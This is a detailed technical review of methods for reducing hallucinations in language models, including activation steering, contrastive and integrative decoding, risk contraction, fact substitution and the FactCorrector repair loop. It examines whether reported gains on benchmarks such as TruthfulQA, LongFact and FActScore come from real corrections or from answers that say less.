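Researchers often test these methods on TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans. It has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. One judge, usually a language model, decides whether an answer is true, and another decides whether it is informative. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as informative if it contains valid information that directly answers the question.

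The benchmark counts an answer as true if it contains no false claims, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would score 100% for truth. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness, and most papers report the product of the two scores.

The product gives only partial protection. Suppose a model answers 100 questions informatively and gets 50 of them right:

| | Original | 20 wrong answers become "no comment" | 20 wrong answers become right |
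|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Informativeness | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Product | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| True and informative answers | 50 | 50 | 70 |

In the middle column, the product rises by six points without any new right answers. If a share t of the answers is right to begin with, refusing only questions the model would have answered wrongly can raise the product by up to ((1 − t) / 2)², or 6.25 points when t is 50%.

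The same two scores also give limits for a stricter measure, the share of answers that are both true and informative. If every uninformative answer is true, this share equals truth + informativeness − 100%. It can't be lower than this or higher than the truth score. In the middle column the lower limit is 50%, which is the correct share.

Neither score is very useful for a 300-word answer, because each judge gives one verdict on the whole text and the benchmark's reference answers cover only the point the question asks about. A judge might mark the whole answer false because of one wrong date among 40 claims, or might miss the error. An answer that loses half its supported claims still counts as informative if it addresses the question.

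### Steering

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, report truth and informativeness separately for their own method, A-LQR, and for several rivals. A-LQR finds its direction at each layer by averaging the model's internal state over examples with the desired behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. Its push at that layer is

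u = (β* − v · z) × K v

where z is the current state, v the direction, and β* the target for how far the state should lie along v. The push therefore shrinks as the state approaches the target. K is a matrix that the team computes beforehand from the way each layer passes on small changes, so that the push at one layer allows for its effect on later ones.

The table gives results for two of the models. The lower limit is calculated from the two scores. The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to see whether steering damaged anything else. ActAdd is an older method that adds a fixed steering vector.

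| Model and method | Truth | Informativeness | Product | Lower limit, true and informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4% | 97.4% | 46.2% | 44.9% | 64.7% |
| with ITI | 59.1% | 90.1% | 53.2% | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| with ActAdd | 65.3% | 90.8% | 59.1% | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| with A-LQR | 65.8% | 96.7% | 63.6% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 57.0% | 97.0% | 55.3% | 54.0% | 82.8% |
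| with ITI | 55.9% | 95.2% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| with A-LQR | 86.8% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 75.4% |

On Llama 3, ITI raises truth by nearly 12 points and lowers informativeness by 7. If the new uninformative answers are all true, only about 4 of the 12 points come from better answers, and the rest come from answers that avoid the question. ITI did less on the other models, where the product of the two scores rose on Qwen 2.5 14B and fell on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 32B. These results come from Skifstad and colleagues' own runs of a rival method, so they may not show ITI at its best.

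A-LQR must have replaced many false answers with true ones that the judges also found informative, so its gain can't come from evading questions. On Llama 3, at most 47.4% of the original answers were both true and informative, compared with at least 62.5% of the steered answers. On Qwen 2.5 32B, that share rose by at least 27 percentage points.

It is less clear how steering changed the model. TruthfulQA's questions invite false beliefs, so a push towards contradicting popular beliefs would earn a high score even if the model became no better at recalling facts. The MMLU results give this reading some support, since A-LQR lowered both Qwen models' scores by about seven points, though it left Llama 3's unchanged. The team tuned every method for its TruthfulQA score and used MMLU only as a check, so the drop is a side effect the tuning didn't account for.

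The results table also contains at least one mistake. Two rival methods have identical scores for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, down to the second decimal and the error margins, which looks like a copying error. This doesn't affect the rows above.

### Contrasting layers in later tests

DoLa did badly when three other groups ran it as a baseline. Cheng and colleagues tried it on six chat models, and it changed F1 on long answers by less than a point in either direction. In *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025), DoLa left Llama 2 7B's truth score almost unchanged, going from 38.2% to 38.4%, but lowered its informativeness from 98.2% to 90.6%. In *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), DoLa made no real difference to Llama 3.1 8B's FActScore on short biographies, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 40.7% to 28.6%.

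The groups used standard implementations, and at least two chose different layers to contrast, so better settings might exist. Still, none of these runs shows a large enough gain on long answers to need working out how much came from correcting errors and how much from removing content.

### Agreement between samples, with claim counts

Integrative Decoding has better evidence because Cheng and colleagues report both precision and a measure of how much the answer contains. One of their tests asks for five achievements of each of 250 computer scientists, and GPT-4 checks each statement against information from Wikipedia. The other uses 120 LongFact prompts that ask for long descriptions of an object. For the LongFact prompts, they report precision and "recall@128", the number of true claims divided by 128. Multiplying that recall by 128 gives the average number of supported claims, and precision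 can then be used to calculate the number of unsupported ones.

Each cell shows greedy decoding first and Integrative Decoding second:

| Model | Correct statements per biography | Accuracy, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Supported claims, LongFact | Unsupported claims, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 → 0.87 | 16.2% → 17.3% | 88.1% → 89.0% | 97 → 99 | 13 → 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28 → 2.00 | 26.6% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 92.2% | 90 → 99 | 10 → 8 |
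| Mistral 7B | 0.93 → 1.11 | 18.6% → 22.6% | 91.2% → 91.8% | 78 → 88 | 8 → 8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.45 → 1.74 | 29.1% → 35.5% | 90.0% → 91.7% | 73 → 82 | 8 → 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.80 → 2.52 | 37.2% → 52.4% | 95.7% → 97.1% | 75 → 89 | 3 → 3 |
| GLM 4 9B | 1.44 → 1.81 | 28.7% → 36.2% | 87.2% → 89.2% | 80 → 85 | 12 → 10 |

In the biographies, dividing the number of correct statements by accuracy gives 4.8 to 5.0 statements per answer in every case, with or without the method. The model made about as many statements as before and got more of them right, so deletion can't explain the gain.

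On LongFact, precision rises by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, but the answers contain 2 to 15 more supported claims and the number of errors hardly changes. Precision rises mostly because the answers are longer and nearly all the added claims are true, whereas a filter raises precision by removing claims. Reporting only precision would therefore understate the improvement.

Repeated or obvious claims could still inflate the counts, because nothing in the scoring removes them, which Core was designed to do. Relying on agreement between samples may also inflate the counts by favouring general statements, since answers that differ on a detail can still agree on the outline. In Cheng and colleagues' example, Qwen lists the achievements of the software engineer David Parnas. The greedy answer contains three false statements, including one that credits him with a "causality criterion" for splitting software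 into modules and another that credits him with a debugging technique called slicing. All five statements in the new answer pass, which raises the supported count by three, but two of them are closer to abstractions than to corrections. One says that he was "instrumental in the advancement of software architecture theory", and the other that his work on "software understanding" was foundational.

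Cheng and colleagues also ran rival methods that show how precision and content can part. Fine-Grained Self-Consistency, a 2024 method, has the model pick out what several samples have in common and write a new answer from it:

| Model and method | Precision, LongFact | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | F1@128 | Informativeness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, greedy | 90.0% | 90 | 10 | 78.8 | 96.6% |
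| Fine-Grained Self-Consistency | 92.5% | 61 | 5 | 60.2 | 93.4% |
| Integrative Decoding | 92.2% | 99 | 8 | 83.6 | 99.0% |
| GLM 4 9B, greedy | 87.2% | 80 | 12 | 72.5 | 97.8% |
| Fine-Grained Self-Consistency | 90.3% | 49 | 5 | 52.8 | 97.8% |
| Integrative Decoding | 89.2% | 85 | 10 | 75.9 | 99.0% |

Fine-Grained Self-Consistency does best on precision for both models. But its answers contain a third fewer supported claims than the greedy ones for Llama 3 and nearly 40% fewer for GLM 4. GLM 4's informativeness score on TruthfulQA doesn't change, but the answers there are only brief sentences, so the score doesn't measure what the long answers lost.

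The comparison isn't quite even, because on LongFact Integrative Decoding used 16 samples and Fine-Grained Self-Consistency used four. Fine-Grained Self-Consistency has to fit all its samples into one prompt, and 16 long answers would exceed many models' limits. F1@128 also penalizes short answers, and even the greedy ones average only about 80 to 110 claims. With K = 64, Fine-Grained Self-Consistency would score about 0.94 on Llama 3 and greedy decoding about 0.95, so a reader who wants only 64 facts would lose very little.

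On TruthfulQA, Integrative Decoding raised Llama 3's truth score from 53.4% to 63.4% and its informativeness from 96.6% to 99.0%, so the gain in truth did not come from evasive answers. But when Chang and colleagues ran the same method on the same model, truth fell from 43.6% to 41.9%. On a smaller Gemma model, truth rose by one point and informativeness fell by 12. The two papers' scores for Llama 3 with greedy decoding also differ by ten points. One paper used GPT-4 as the judge and the other used GPT-4o, and the questions and prompts may have differed too. Nobody has yet rerun the LongFact test, which is the source of the method's claim counts.

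### Monitoring Decoding borrows a larger model's knowledge

Chang and colleagues object that agreement between samples doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong, because the model will repeat the error in most samples. Monitoring Decoding instead checks the text against a larger model of the same family, such as Llama 2 70B for Llama 2 7B.

The small model writes a few tokens at a time. For each token, the method divides the larger model's probability by the small model's. If the small model gave a word a probability of 90% and the larger model gives it 30%, the ratio is a third. The method then adds up the ratios, giving earlier tokens more weight. When the sum falls below a threshold, it rejects the tokens and tries alternatives. It takes the small model's top candidates at each position, keeps the few paths with the best ratios, and continues from the best one. In one of the paper's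 examples, changing the first word from "24" to "It" turned a false answer into a true one.

These are the results for greedy decoding and Monitoring Decoding:

| Model | Truth, TruthfulQA | Informativeness, TruthfulQA | Right answers, TriviaQA | Right answers, maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.2% → 44.1% | 98.2% → 98.0% | 64.8% → 72.1% | 24.2% → 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.6% → 47.1% | 96.5% → 95.3% | 72.4% → 80.8% | 81.4% → 85.2% |
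| Gemma 2 2B | 45.5% → 54.7% | 93.3% → 96.8% | 54.0% → 64.6% | 60.9% → 79.9% |

By the lower limit, the share of true and informative answers must have risen for Llama 2 and Gemma 2. For Llama 3 the scores allow no change at all. (The combined score printed for Gemma 2 is 50.2%, but with these two scores at least 51.5% of the answers must be both.)

The trivia and maths results are easier to interpret because each question has one answer and a refusal earns nothing, so higher accuracy means the model gave more right answers. On trivia, it gave 7 to 11 more per 100 questions. However, the trivia scoring accepts any response that contains the right answer, so a response naming two candidates can be marked correct.

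The correct answers come at least partly from the larger model, so this is closer to retrieval than to steering. The main comparison doesn't include the larger model on its own, so it doesn't show how much of that model's accuracy the method recovers or whether using that model directly would be simpler. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Skifstad and colleagues test long answers, and accuracy on single questions can't show whether either method would add supported claims to a biography or leave some out.

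### Descape and a 20-point gain without claim counts

Ryu and colleagues do test biographies. Their method, Descape, assumes that certain middle layers contribute most to recalling facts. To find them, the team switches off the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer thought to store most factual knowledge) in seven neighbouring layers at a time and measures how far the probability of a right answer falls. The seven layers with the largest effect become the reference. A token's signal δ is the log of the ratio of its probability with those layers on to its probability with them off.

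Factual words such as names and numbers have a high δ, and function words have a δ near zero. Very high values are more common among hallucinated tokens. Descape therefore scores each candidate token v as

score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + 0.3 (the last term only if 0.5 ≤ δ < 3)

A token with δ = 5 has its probability multiplied by about 0.37, and one with δ = 2 by about 1.35. A small probe estimates δ, so the model doesn't have to run twice. The method uses beam search, keeping five partial answers at a time and returning the one with the best total score.

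| Model | FActScore, greedy | FActScore, ordinary beam search | FActScore, Descape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1% | 44.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.7% | 41.4% | 40.8% |

The method gains 20 points on Llama 3.1 and essentially none on the other two models. The prompt asks for a biography of three to five sentences, and Ryu and colleagues don't report how many claims the answers contain. Deletion alone could produce the gain only if the method removed 30% of Llama's claims and every removed claim was unsupported. Corrections alone would need to change 20 in every 100 claims from unsupported to supported. The published scores are consistent with either explanation or a mix of the two.

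There are hints that Descape didn't simply shorten the answers. In the two sample biographies, Descape's versions are about as long as the greedy ones and contain at least as many names and dates. The greedy biography of George Washington falsely says that he graduated from the College of William & Mary, while Descape's instead gives his parents' names and the cause of his death. On short factual questions, Descape made Llama's responses about four times as long. But two selected examples and results from a different task can't replace a count of claims.

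It is also uncertain how much of the 20-point gap comes from the signal. In a smaller test on 100 biographies, the team set the penalty and the bonus to zero, leaving only the search procedure. That version scored 57.8%, while the full method scored 61.6% in one run and 61.0% in another, so the signal added 3.2 to 3.8 points. The rest of the gap may come from an easier set of people or from details of the search, such as how it adjusts scores for length.

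On TruthfulQA, Descape's results differ from ITI's. Llama answered more questions directly but was no more truthful overall, with informativeness rising from 69.9% to 78.2% and the truth score slipping from 62.9% to 62.0%. All informativeness scores in this paper are far below the roughly 95% in the other papers, presumably because it used a different judge and asked for one-sentence answers. The combined score rises by 1.8 to 4.1 points across the three models. In the 100-question tests, two runs of the same configuration differed by 4.6 points, so a gain of two points on the full set could be partly noise.

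Corrections usually risk removing content, but here the responses to short questions got longer. On one question set, Llama's average response grew from 12 tokens to 44, but the share containing the right answer barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.8%. On TriviaQA, the share rose from 41.9% to 49.6% as responses grew from 4 tokens to 16. This measure gives credit for a right answer anywhere in the response, so it can miss false claims that a longer response adds.

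One experiment makes it possible to count the answers Descape fixed and broke. On questions that require combining two facts, ordinary beam search got 34.67% right and Descape got 35.67%, and Descape kept 84.62% of the answers that beam search had right. These percentages fit a sample of 300 questions, with 104 right before and 107 after. If the sample was that size, Descape kept 88 of the original right answers, lost 16 and gained 19, so the one-point gain in accuracy came from 35 changed outcomes.

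### Directions that detect errors but don't correct them

ITI and similar methods assume that a direction that separates true statements from false ones can also turn a false answer into a true one. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen 2.5 (7 billion).

Each model answered 500 questions from TriviaQA. For each model, the team trained a probe to predict from its internal state whether an answer would be wrong, and used the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers as the steering direction. They then added a multiple of that direction, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, to the internal state just before the model wrote its first token. Finally, they counted how many of the originally wrong answers became right.

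No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Judging by the models' accuracy, there were roughly 2,400 wrong answers to correct.

The probes worked only moderately well, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's own confidence in its words did better than the probe. The largest gap is 0.157 in the text but 0.101 in the table. The probe's advantage is that it can flag a question before the model has written anything, which could trigger a search or a refusal.

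A result of exactly zero is a little suspicious, because any disturbance strong enough to change many answers should correct a few wrong ones by luck. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so their steering may have been too weak to matter. They applied it at one layer and one position, whereas A-LQR steers at every layer for every new token. They also say that broader interventions might succeed.

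Still, detection is probably easier than correction. A probe only has to predict whether the model is likely to be wrong, while correcting an answer to "Who wrote this book?" requires a particular name. If the model has never learned the name, steering along a single direction won't supply it. For many TruthfulQA questions, the model has probably seen both the popular misconception and the correct answer, so steering may be enough to make it prefer the correct one. That would explain how A-LQR can add 15 points or more on TruthfulQA while steering on trivia corrects nothing, but the two studies also differ in method, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

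## Intervening early and measuring the rest of the answer at fixed length

Intervening at one point in an answer can change what the model writes afterwards, and most of the gain that Prasad and colleagues reported came from these later changes. Two experiments from 2026 intervene at a few places, score the text that follows, and test whether their gains came from the model writing less.

### Contracting decoding risk

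The first experiment comes from a July 2026 study of how hallucination changes with model size. In biographies written by Qwen3, a family of open models, the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer was 90% for the smallest model and 20% for the largest. By the end of an answer, the share had risen by about 3 points for the smallest model and 22 for the largest. The study divides the rise by the starting share, which gives 3% and 110%, and concludes that larger models degrade more as they write. But the share rose by 24 points for a mid-sized model with 4 billion parameters, more than for the largest, so part of the trend comes from dividing by a smaller starting share.

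False claims also tended to follow one another. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% after a supported one. The gap of 0.21 is close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues measured between neighbouring claims for a Llama model of the same size.

The experiment tries to interrupt such runs by changing how the model picks its next word. A larger model from the same family runs alongside it. For each candidate token x, the method compares the two models' probabilities:

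δ(x) = log p(x) − log p_large(x)

A positive δ means that the smaller model gives the token a higher probability than the larger one does. The average of δ, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, measures how far the two models differ overall. The study calls the variance of δ "decoding risk". When it is high, the outcome depends heavily on which token the model draws.

Contracting the risk means replacing the smaller model's probabilities p with new ones, q, that keep the average and shrink the variance:

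mean of δ under q = mean of δ under p

variance of δ under q = ρ × variance of δ under p

The main settings for ρ were 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose the model is about to write Marie Curie's year of birth and has three candidates, with these made-up probabilities:

| Year | Smaller model | Larger model | After contraction, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 (correct) | 50% | 80% | 33% |
| 1868 | 30% | 17% | 60% |
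| 1871 | 20% | 3% | 7% |

Contraction moves probability towards the middle of the list, regardless of which token is correct. The year that the larger model rates least plausible nearly disappears, but the correct year also becomes less likely because it lies at the other extreme. The study's design allows this loss because the aim was to test the effect of variance alone, and removing only the overrated tokens would pass the larger model's answers to the smaller one. Real lists of candidates are longer, so the correct token may lose less than it does here.

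The method takes the larger model's top choice and measures how much the smaller model underrates it. It contracts the risk only when this gap is two standard deviations above that model's usual level. Each contraction lasts two tokens and starts at the token where the gap occurs or up to two tokens later. The method changed the probabilities for 16 to 48 tokens in an average answer.

Each run has a paired control that starts from the same prompt and uses the same random numbers but doesn't change the probabilities, so without any contraction the two runs would produce identical text. Both stop at 256 tokens, and a Claude model with web search extracts the claims and labels them.

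### How much deletion the result would need

The share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The table gives the published shares and claim counts, with supported claims estimated as P × N. The last column shows the fraction of claims a perfect filter would have to delete to produce the same fall, which is 1 − (1 − u₀) / (1 − u₁) when the share drops from u₀ to u₁.

| Model | Unsupported share | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Change in claims | Cut needed by deletion alone |
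|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.4% → 21.6% | 6.69 → 6.17 | 3.1 → 4.8 | −8% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% → 11.9% | 8.30 → 7.91 | 4.5 → 7.0 | −5% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% → 39.4% | 7.68 → 7.32 | 3.0 → 4.4 | −5% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.4% → 21.9% | 8.52 → 8.19 | 5.3 → 6.4 | −4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.6% → 12.8% | 8.48 → 7.65 | 5.5 → 6.7 | −10% | 25% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.9% → 8.8% | 8.25 → 8.60 | 6.4 → 7.8 | +4% | 14% |

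Deletion alone can't explain these results. It comes closest to doing so for Qwen3 8B, which made 10% fewer claims. If every lost claim had been unsupported, its share of unsupported claims would have fallen to 27.5%, more than twice the measured 12.8%. The estimated number of supported claims rises for all six models, by between one and two and a half per answer.

The study argues more broadly that a change of under 10% in the number of claims can't produce falls of this size. That is true for these models but not in general. For example, 21.9% of Qwen3 14B's claims are unsupported, so a perfect filter that removed 10% of all its claims would lower the unsupported share by 40%. The argument gets weaker as models get more accurate, because deleting a few well-chosen claims then removes most of the errors.

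The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The team tried 12 combinations of strength and timing and reported the best one for each model, and four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average difference between paired answers is 24.7 points, while the two shares in the table differ by 32.8 points. Its unsupported share therefore fell by 45% on the paired figure and 60% on the table's. But when contraction began at the trigger, both strengths reduced errors in all six models, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing the best setting for each model.

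The study acknowledges that the method is also an upper bound on what such a controller could do, because it needs a stronger model running at every step. As with Monitoring Decoding, it is unclear why one wouldn't let the larger model write the answer.

### What the claim counts miss

An answer of 256 tokens is about 190 words long, and the verifier found seven or eight claims in it. Min and colleagues' annotators found more than four per sentence on average. Each claim in this experiment must therefore combine several details, so an answer could lose a date or a name without its claim count falling.

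The claims could also have become more obvious. Contraction penalises extreme disagreement in both directions, and where the smaller model is guessing at a name, a token in the middle of the list may well be a general word that avoids the name. Padding of the kind the Core filter removes would lower the unsupported share without changing the claim count. The study found almost no change in how varied the wording was, but that measure would not distinguish "born in Poland" from "born in Warsaw". Running Core on the saved answers, or applying the measure of detail from Goren and colleagues, would show whether this happened. Neither requires generating new text.

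The study's rates also exclude claims that the verifier can't settle, so turning a false claim into an uncheckable one lowers the unsupported share. A second test shows this effect by contracting the risk only in the words between two consecutive false claims and then checking the second claim. For Llama 3.2 3B at ρ = 0.5, the new claim was supported in 10 cases, unsupported in 17 and undecidable in 12. The study reports that contraction prevented 37% of the false claims (10 of 27), but only 26% of all 39 new claims were supported.

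A more basic problem with this second test is that the team picked passages where the second claim was false, so the control's error rate is 100% by construction and any change can only lower it. Cases selected for being extreme look more ordinary when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether talking to an AI weakens conspiracy beliefs, faced the same problem because it admitted only participants who already endorsed a conspiracy theory fairly strongly. To measure how much their belief would fall anyway, it gave a control group admitted under the same rule a conversation about something else. That group's belief fell by only 1.4 points.

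The July study's figures suggest how much an equivalent control might matter. In ordinary mixed answers, a claim that follows an unsupported one is itself supported 32% of the time for Qwen3 1.7B, 40% for the 4B model and 50% for the 8B model. Redrawing the second claim without any contraction might therefore "prevent" errors at about those rates. Contraction prevented 21% to 28% of errors for the 1.7B model, 50% to 52% for the 4B model and 33% to 39% for the 8B model, so it clearly exceeded this rough baseline only for the 4B model. The comparison is harsh on contraction, because the selected passages are probably harder than average and the shared random numbers keep the new text close to the old. But without a control that redraws the claim, there is no way to tell how much of the effect is due to contraction.

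The main result could suffer from a milder form of the same problem, since the team also selected those answers for containing a false claim. However, the team also tried widening the variance (ρ above 1), which disturbs the word choices at the same moments. If any disturbance helped, widening should have reduced errors too, but for Qwen3 and OLMo it made almost no difference or made things worse.

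This control is weaker than it looks because the software limited how far the variance could widen, so ρ = 1.25 and ρ = 1.5 gave identical results. If the limit left the probabilities nearly unchanged, the effect would be near zero whether or not widening matters. For the two Llama models, the limit made the variance shrink instead of widen, and errors fell.

### Replacing the first error

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, intervened more directly by replacing the first false fact in an answer and letting the model continue from there. They asked each of three chat models 200 questions from SimpleQA and told them to answer completely. Of the 600 answers, 128 contained a wrong fact and at least one further claim built on it. They dropped 17 in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111. ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest model, wrote 72 of these, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 21,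 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 18.

Suppose a model is asked when a little-known chemist won a medal, gives the wrong year, and then describes that year's ceremony. The team cut such an answer at the year and prepared two new versions, one continuing from the correct year and the other from a different wrong year. The team also asked the question again from scratch to find out whether the model knew the answer. Two annotators then counted the unsupported claims after the cut without knowing which version they were reading. They agreed almost perfectly on which answers contained an error.

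The correct fact helped a great deal. The share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The team had set a drop of 20 points as the threshold for success before scoring anything. (An earlier version of the article reported a slightly larger drop. The team later found that its first analysis had overwritten some answers when two models got the same question wrong, leaving 90 items instead of 111.)

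The correct fact probably did not work by helping the model use what it already knew, because the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked directly. The different wrong fact also worked about as well as the correct one. On the 97 items where the model refused neither version, 45.4% of the answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one. The difference could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval runs from 5 points in favour of the correct fact to 18 points in favour of the wrong one, so any advantage of the correct fact is small beside the 44-point drop.

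The wrong fact serves as a placebo. In both versions the researchers interrupt the answer at the same place, insert a plausible fact and have the model write a new continuation, so only the truth of the inserted fact differs. If the correct fact helped because it was correct, the wrong one should have helped less. It didn't, so the gain must come from something the two versions have in common.

Sadi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gain, which their design can't separate. Changing the fact may stop the model from building further claims on the original one. Or some of the later errors may have been independent guesses that the model happened to make the first time. In that case, the gain is partly regression to the mean, because the team selected answers that already had a wrong fact and something built on it. An extra condition that replaced the model's wrong fact with a reworded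 version of it would help distinguish the two explanations.

The only reliable difference in accuracy between the two versions is the one fact the researchers inserted. A system that corrects an early claim can be credited with that claim, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the correction to make the rest of the answer more accurate.

The result may not carry over to questions the models can answer, where a correct fact might help more. Sadi and colleagues' questions were so obscure that the models had little knowledge to recover. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that models often stood by false claims they could recognise as false when asked separately. Qwen3.6-27B made later errors in 3 of 14 answers after the correct fact and 7 of 14 after the wrong one, which faintly suggests a difference, but 14 items are too few to test.

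### The length and refusal checks

Sadi and colleagues found that the new continuations were about as long as the original ones, so shorter length doesn't explain why they had fewer errors. The median was 29 words in the original answers, 28 after the correct fact and 29 after the wrong one.

However, answers of equal length can still contain different numbers of claims. *CONCOR* (2026), which studies models that describe images, gave a model either a neutral or a descriptive opening for the same picture and cut the two continuations to the same number of tokens. The model mentioned 135 objects in total after the neutral opening and 195 after the descriptive one. The share of mentions that were false hardly changed (23.7% and 24.1%), but the share of answers with at least one false object rose from 20.0% to 31.7% because the model made more claims.

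Sadi and colleagues' main outcome, whether an answer has any later error, has the same weakness. The annotators counted unsupported claims but not supported ones, so the results show that errors fell but not what replaced them. The 28 words after a corrected fact might contain two true claims, or a general remark with nothing to check. Counting the supported claims in the same 333 texts would answer the question.

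Refusals could also have distorted the comparison. The model refused to continue 5 times after the correct fact and 12 times after the wrong one. Sadi and colleagues treated these as missing, which is a sensible middle course, since a refusal contains no errors but no information either. The published counts make it possible to try the alternatives:

| Treatment of refusals | Answers with an error, correct fact | Answers with an error, wrong fact |
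|---|---|---|
| Missing (97 items) | 45% | 39% |
| Error-free (111 items) | 46% | 34–36% |
| Errors (111 items) | 50% | 45–47% |

The wrong fact does at least as well as the correct one in every row, so the placebo result doesn't depend on the choice. But the refusals were on the harder items. In nine cases the model refused only after the wrong fact, and the counts imply that in seven of those it made a later error after the correct fact. Scoring refusals as error-free would therefore have made the wrong fact look clearly better than the correct one.

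### What a full test would include

Neither experiment has every safeguard:

| | Risk contraction | Fact substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | Same prompt and random numbers | Same text up to the first error |
| Length | Whole answer capped at 256 tokens | Not fixed, but medians of 28 and 29 words |
| Claims counted | Supported and unsupported | Unsupported only |
| Placebo | Widened variance, which the software limited | A different wrong fact |

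A combined design would start both continuations from the same text, stop them at the same length, and count supported, unsupported and uncheckable claims in each. It would also include a placebo that disturbs the answer just as much without the supposed benefit. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, editing a chosen keyword changed the measured score by 0.453 on average for wrong answers, while editing a random stretch of text changed it by 0.037. The small placebo effect is strong evidence that targeting the keyword caused the larger change, provided the random edits were large enough to have had an effect.

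Another way to rule out gains from saying less is to use a task with one fixed answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models replace each letter in long DNA sequences with its partner, a task where leaving something out or being vague can't improve the score. They then corrupted correct letters or fixed wrong ones earlier in a model's answer and had it write a later letter again.

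Earlier letters did affect later ones, and corrupting them hurt more than fixing them helped. The accuracy of the whole preceding text mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Longer answers were also less accurate, but 95% of that loss had happened by about the 67th letter. Unlike in the fact-substitution experiment, the truth of the earlier text mattered here. One likely reason is that the prompt supplies the rule, which is all the model needs to get the next letter right. The task requires no recall of facts, so the measurement is clean, but the results are weak evidence about biographies.

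Most of the burden of the combined design comes from checking and discarded data. The July study used only about 25 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, but each claim needs a web search. Fact substitution needs two handwritten replacements per answer and people to score the results, and fewer than one answer in five qualified. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the correct fact and the placebo, Sadi and colleagues would need about 250 usable pairs instead of 97, which at their rate means collecting some 1,500 answers.

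Measuring at a fixed length also hides some gains. Integrative Decoding improved long answers mostly by adding true claims, and a 256-token cap would cut off many of those claims. Such methods need both the capped comparison and one where each answer ends naturally.

Finally, both experiments used only answers that already contained an error. In ordinary use a controller would also act on error-free answers, where contraction can replace a correct word, as in the Curie example. Running the same paired test on those answers would show how many supported claims the intervention breaks.

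## Re-scoring corrected answers for completeness

Risk contraction left answers with about as many claims as before, but a count of claims doesn't show whether the answer still contains the facts a reader would look for. FactCorrector repairs finished answers, and its developers scored the same corrections for precision, for F1@K and for completeness against outside sources.

### How FactCorrector repairs an answer

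Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, add a rewriting step to FactReasoner, an automatic scorer that several of them had published the year before. The loop runs as follows:

1. The scorer splits the answer into atomic claims and rewords each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. It searches Google for each claim and keeps the top three results.
3. A language model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages support or contradict one another. Each verdict comes with a probability.
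4. A probabilistic model combines the verdicts. Every claim starts at 50%. A claim that ends above 50% counts as true, one below 50% as false, and one still at 50% as unverified.
5. A rewriting model receives the answer, the false claims with all the passages connected to them, and the unverified claims, which it is meant to leave out.
6. The scorer checks the new version. If precision has risen, the new version replaces the old one and the loop repeats until precision reaches a set threshold. Otherwise the loop stops.

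The loop can therefore correct false claims, but it deletes unverified claims by design. The test in step 6 measures only precision, so the loop would accept a version that had lost half its content.

The team compared FactCorrector with four other methods. RAC corrects each claim using only the documents retrieved for that claim. CRITIC has a model search and revise over several rounds. The other two are single prompts that instruct the model to correct the answer without copying the original. One relies on the model's memory, and the other supplies search results for the question and limits the model to them.

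### Precision and F1@K side by side

The main test, Veli5, has 200 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Forum users wrote about half of the answers, and a language model wrote the other half to be deliberately false. In one false answer, Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name. Errors like that are easier to find than a birth year that is off by one.

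Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report relative gains:

G = 2 × (after − before) / (after + before)

G runs from −2 to 2. A gain of 0.315 means that a score is about 37% higher than before, and a gain of 0.2325 means about 26%. The table averages the gains over four language models:

| Corrector | Precision | Recall up to K | F1@K | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 0.315 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.090 |
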